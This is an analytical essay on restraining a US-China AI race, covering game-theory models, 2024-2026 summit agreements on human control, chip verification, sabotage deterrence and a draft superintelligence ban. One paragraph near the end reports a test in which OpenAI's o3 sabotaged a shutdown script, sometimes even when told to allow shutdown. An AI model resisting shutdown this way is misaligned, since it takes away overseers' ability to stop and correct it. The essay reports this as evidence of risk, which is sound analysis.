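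AI also brings civilian benefits that most weapons don't, but these justify a race only to the extent that racing brings them sooner. Suppose civilian AI will be worth 10 a year and a careful pace would delay it by one year. Racing then gains 10. If racing also adds a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 in damage, the expected loss is also 10, and the net gain is zero. This added risk is part of the cost c in the RAND model, and nobody has measured it.

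## What could restrain the race?

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, neither state has a reason to hold back. If they play repeatedly, each can punish the other later for racing now, which gives both a reason to hold back. Abraham and colleagues extended their RAND model to find out when the threat of punishment is enough to prevent a race to AGI.

In the longer game, two countries choose between the baseline and accelerated paths in every round. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in that round. The countries then collect interim payoffs, which stand for the value of the weaker AI they have so far, and choose again. If AGI does arrive, the game ends with the payoffs T, R, P and S from the one-round version. The interim payoffs to the country in the row are:

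| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country restrains** | C | E |
| **Country races** | F | D |

Suppose each country holds back as long as the other does, but races forever once the other has raced. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. If both countries hold back, they can expect p/(1 − p) rounds of interim payoffs before AGI arrives, which is nine rounds if p is 0.9 and only one if p is 0.5. Restraint is therefore worth

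R + [p/(1 − p)]C.

A country that defects races alone for one round. If AGI arrives in that round, it gets T. If not, it gets F and both countries race from then on. Defection is worth

(1 − p)T + p(F + P + [p/(1 − p)]D).

Restraint lasts if the first amount is larger. With the payoffs from the one-round model, this becomes

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)g + p(F − D).

The left side is what a defector loses through the shared danger c and lower interim payoffs, and the right side is what it gains from racing alone for one round.

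Abraham and colleagues give no numbers. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma with A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1, and add C = 0.3, D = 0.2, E = 0.1 and F = 0.5:

| p | Average wait for AGI | Value of restraint | Value of defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 8.70 | 7.27 |
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 6.30 | 6.35 |

In this example, restraint and racing pay equally when p is about 0.52. Restraint fails when AGI seems near, because too little time is left for punishment to matter. Without the threat of punishment, restraint would fail at every value of p, since racing alone pays more whether AGI arrives (7 against 6) or not (0.5 against 0.3). The threat is believable because a country whose rival races does better by racing too.

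An agreement that relies on the threat of later punishment would not work if both countries knew exactly when AGI would arrive. Nobody could punish a defection in the last round, so both would race then. They would therefore have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and so on back to the first. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by making the date uncertain, but they also keep p, the chance of another round, fixed. If governments could see AGI approaching, p would fall. An agreement might then last for years and collapse when it mattered most, and a government that expected the collapse would have less reason to comply in the meantime.

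Restraint also has to be sufficiently better than mutual racing in the rounds before AGI. If mutual racing were worth 0.4 a round instead of 0.2, defection would be worth 8.89 at p = 0.9, more than the 8.70 from restraint. A government that expects fast AI development to make it rich long before AGI has little to fear from a rival that retaliates by racing.

A round lasts as long as it takes a country to notice a defection and respond. If AGI has an even chance of arriving each year and a round lasts a year, then p, the chance that a round passes without AGI, is 0.5, and restraint just fails. If inspectors could catch a defector within six months, p would rise to about 0.71 per round, even with the same AGI timeline. The interim payoffs would halve because the rounds are half as long. Restraint would then be worth 6.36 and defection 5.93, so restraint would hold.

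### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not provide for inspections or penalties. Both sides also gave up little by making it, since leaders already have strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war.

Trump and Xi have since discussed AI more broadly, and at their September 2026 summit in Washington they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on its risks and benefits. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue's name doesn't show that either government is preparing for AI far beyond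 human ability.

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would report. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese network without orders, Washington could use the channel to explain before China retaliated. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered the attack might give the same one.

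Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more ambitious aim before the next summit, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Joint testing could turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game if it convinced both governments that the shared danger was large enough. Abraham and colleagues stress that the two governments need a shared assessment of the risk, and that each needs to know the other has accepted it.

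Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version would cover a single drone strike, but the second might not.

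The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is different again. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure the technology "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military decisions or attribute any commitment on AI to Trump. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

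Both accounts may be accurate, since leaders can agree on something in conversation that one side leaves out of its press release. But if China later let an AI system direct a major attack, the United States could not cite Xinhua's report to show that China had broken a commitment.

Competition continued meanwhile. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

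### Wider talks on military AI

The United States and China have both become less interested in wider agreements. Both endorsed a call for responsible military AI at an international summit in The Hague in 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final document but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither power was among them. The Royal Australian Air Force notes that the two powers were "less engaged" at a recent summit and suggests that middle powers could help write their own rules. Such rules might shape what middle powers buy and how they train, but they can't restrain the United States and China, the main competitors in the race.

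Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Many want to ban those that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any military power that expects to gain from autonomous weapons can block a treaty.

### Would human control slow the race?

Requiring human approval for attacks limits how states use AI, but not how fast they develop it. The United States could keep to the Shenzhen understanding and still train larger models, buy more drones and field new software within the 30 days Hegseth ordered. In the RAND model, the requirement would not change the gain from speed.

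The rule may not change the use of AI much either. Admiral Cooper said that people were still choosing the targets during the war with Iran, so by his account American forces already complied. Human involvement means less when the person has less time to think. An officer who approves 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift has an average of 43 seconds for each.

Human control could still make an accidental war less likely, but it may also make racing more tempting. Suppose g is 2 and the shared danger c is 3, mostly from the risk that machines start a war. The countries are then in an assurance game, where each gets 6 if both hold back or 3 if both race. If human control lowers c to 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and each gets 5 if both race. Countries that would have raced anyway are better off by 2, but countries that would have held back are worse off by 1.

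The rule would matter most, and be hardest to keep, if machines came to fight much faster than people can decide, as the Chinese and American writers on "singularity" and "hyperwar" expect. Each side would then want to remove the human before the other did. Neither could see whether the other had done so, because a command centre looks the same from outside whether an officer approves each strike or merely watches. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because a president or party leader wants personal control over them whatever the rival does. A promise to keep that control therefore doesn't need to be verified by inspectors.

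### What inspectors could check

An agreement to slow the race itself would have to limit something that outsiders can observe. Because so few companies make advanced chips, proposals for verification start by counting them and then try to establish what they are doing:

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Missing chips, and clusters larger than a country has declared | Chips smuggled before the count or made in secret | Legal sales leave records, but countries would have to share them |
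| Satellites and power readings | Large data centres and roughly how much computing they can do | What the chips compute, and work spread over many small sites | Usable now |
| Location checks | A chip that has left its declared region | A chip whose owner has disconnected it | Software exists for some chips, but owners can choose not to use it |
| Records of training runs | A forbidden run on declared chips | A run on undeclared chips | Research |
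| Hardware guarantees | An attempt to run forbidden work, which the chip would block | Older chips and successful tampering | Research, and they would need new chips |

Inspectors can use a site's power draw to estimate the most AI chips it could be running. One of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so a site that draws 100 megawatts can run about 70,000 of them. Inspectors would then know that the site was big enough to train a frontier model, but not whether it was training one or answering customers' questions. The two are also becoming harder to tell apart, because developers now do part of their training by having a model generate and grade huge numbers of answers.

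Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen therefore can't appear to be in Singapore. Its owner can stop it replying, but inspectors would then at least know which chips to look for.

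In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips regularly store a fingerprint of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check how the chips had been used. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors could repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. They wouldn't need to examine every chip. If 1 per cent of a country's declared chips took part in a secret run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would still have to enter the building where the chips are kept, and what they learned there could help them steal the model or attack the site.

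Hardware guarantees would go further by building the limit into the chip. A secure component would stop the chip from taking part in a training run above an agreed size, and a sealed case would show if anyone had tampered with the component. Nobody could add such a component to the millions of chips already in use, so an agreement that relied on it would have to wait for countries to replace them. Each country would also have to trust that the other hadn't hidden a switch in the design that could turn off its rival's data centres in a war.

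Smuggling is a more immediate problem for counting chips. The Center for a New American Security's lowest estimate was that 10,000 chips were smuggled into China in one year. Dodge and Hochberg describe a case in which Singapore charged three men with misstating the destination of servers to Dell and Supermicro. They also cite a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents, which found at least 11 organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. A first count would therefore miss an unknown number of chips. It could still detect a state's secret project if the project needed a million chips, but not if it needed only ten thousand.

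### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage can restrain states without a treaty. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, the paper argues, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and bomb data centres if these failed. A state that expected this would have less reason to try. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' situation. To keep it stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate and to build large data centres away from cities.

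The threat of sabotage lowers the expected payoff from racing. In the RAND example, a country gains 1 by racing against a rival that holds back. If sabotage would lower its payoff by 4, a chance of more than 25 per cent of being sabotaged wipes out the gain. Above 50 per cent, holding back is the best choice even against a rival that races. Sabotage therefore doesn't have to be certain to deter a country, but the rival has to find the project, recognize when to act and be able to do enough damage.

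A giant data centre is easy to find, but the decisive progress inside it may not be visible. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI that improves AI with little human help. Better software could make this possible on the same chips, without changing how the building looks from above. A spy inside the laboratory might notice, but relying on one spy would be extremely risky for a government.

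It is also hard to say when a state has gone too far, because AI research is automated gradually, with no event as obvious as an army crossing a border. METR's estimate that AI had probably helped to double Anthropic's rate of improvement could be a sign that the process has begun. If China had declared AI-accelerated research a red line, it would have to decide whether a doubling justified an attack or whether to wait for a tripling. A racing state could stay just below the level of automation that its rival would fight over until it was too strong to stop. An earlier red line, such as a limit on the size of training runs, would be easier to see, but few governments would start a war over a training run that might only produce a better chatbot.

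Sabotage may also do too little damage or too much. Around 2009 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. No war followed, which supports the view that states can keep covert sabotage limited. But Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. An AI laboratory can recover even more easily if it keeps copies of its model elsewhere. The attacker would then have to strike again, perhaps with missiles, and a nuclear power might not treat a missile strike on its territory as limited.

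RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after it is attacked, whereas the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues requires a state to attack first, based on what it thinks its rival is about to achieve. If it guesses wrong, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial project.

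States that expect sabotage will also hide, bury or disperse their data centres, which would weaken deterrence and make inspections harder. The threat of sabotage could support an agreement if both governments treated it as a last resort against cheating, but a state that keeps making small attacks will have trouble persuading its victim to admit inspectors.

### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangers from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Mike Mullen. A short statement can attract such different people partly because it leaves out how the ban would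 be enforced.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also wants a halt, tried to fill that gap in a draft treaty the following month. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The upper limit is far below what today's frontier models need and about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Countries would have to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. People could keep using existing models.

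The limit on clusters is so low because a large cluster can reach 10^24 operations quickly. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, though in practice it reaches perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 16 would need five years to reach 10^24 operations, while one of 10,000, the lowest estimate of a year's smuggling into China, would need three days. The treaty would therefore work against chips that inspectors could find, but one large undeclared site could defeat it within a week.

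The limits would also have to tighten over time. Epoch AI found that, for language models up to 2023, better methods cut the computing needed to train a given model to about a third each year. If that rate continued, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the 16 hidden chips could train it in 18 days. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. This restriction is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few people can do some of this research with a whiteboard and a small computer.

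An effective ban would protect every state from defeat by whoever built superintelligence first. It would also delay AGI, which raises p in the RAND model and leaves more time to punish a defector. But a ban is hard to reach because both governments are likely to consider one only if they believe AGI is close, and it becomes easier to keep once they believe AGI is far off.

Governments would also have to give up better civilian models, and Trump opposed much milder rules in Shenzhen. A government would probably accept such a ban only after a serious accident, or after concluding from tests that the next generation of models could escape human control.

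### Would China cheat?

Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Washington research institute long sceptical of arms control, Dodge and Hochberg say they think any such treaty would bind only the United States. They say China has treated trade agreements this way, keeping the benefits and using its power to avoid the obligations. In their view, China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization is an attempt to write rules that slow the leading country and spread its technology.

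They also argue that a treaty can leave the honest side ignorant. If the United States stopped working on a forbidden system while China continued in secret, American experts would understand the threat less and less. Catching a violation may not be enough either, and they cite the Treaty of Versailles as an example.

Soviet history supports part of this. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and after signing it in 1972 the Soviet Union secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in the world, employing tens of thousands of people. The Soviet Union also broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found it in 1983, before it was working, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to tear it down. It gained a great deal from the secret weapons programme but very little from the radar,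 which the United States could see being built.

In the repeated RAND model, neither country trusts the other. Each holds back because it expects to do worse by racing, and would cheat if it could get away with it. An agreement on AI therefore doesn't have to assume that China is honest, provided the United States could catch it cheating in time to respond.

The punishment in that model is also easier to carry out than the one the democracies avoided in the 1930s, when stopping Hitler meant risking a war. If China broke an AI agreement, the United States could start racing again, which many American officials and companies would like to do anyway. But how well this threat deters cheating depends on how quickly the United States could resume. It would need to keep its chips, power supply and engineers ready, and it still might not catch a cheat with a year's head start.

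Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspection is almost impossible because nobody can see what a model is for and governments can't cap computing time or talent. This is persuasive for models and talent but much less so for chips, because they themselves propose denying China chips and chipmaking machines, and think tight controls could preserve that advantage for up to ten years. If Washington can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, inspectors with access to Chinese data centres should be able to count them at least as well. If smuggling makes counting hopeless, it also undermines the export controls.

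Dodge and Hochberg also offer evidence of a danger that export controls wouldn't remove. They cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in 7. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that stopping the spread of such capabilities is very important, yet they advise the United States to go as fast as possible. If American models built in a hurry may resist control, denying chips to China protects Americans from only part of the risk.

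Their strongest point is that China has a good reason to seek a pause while it is behind. A pause would let China catch up if only the United States observed it, but if both countries did, it would preserve the American lead in models and computing power, so China would not obviously gain more from it. Beijing might even refuse for that reason. The two governments could find out without giving up much by starting with a small step, such as exchanging lists of their largest data centres and letting each other's satellites and spies check them.
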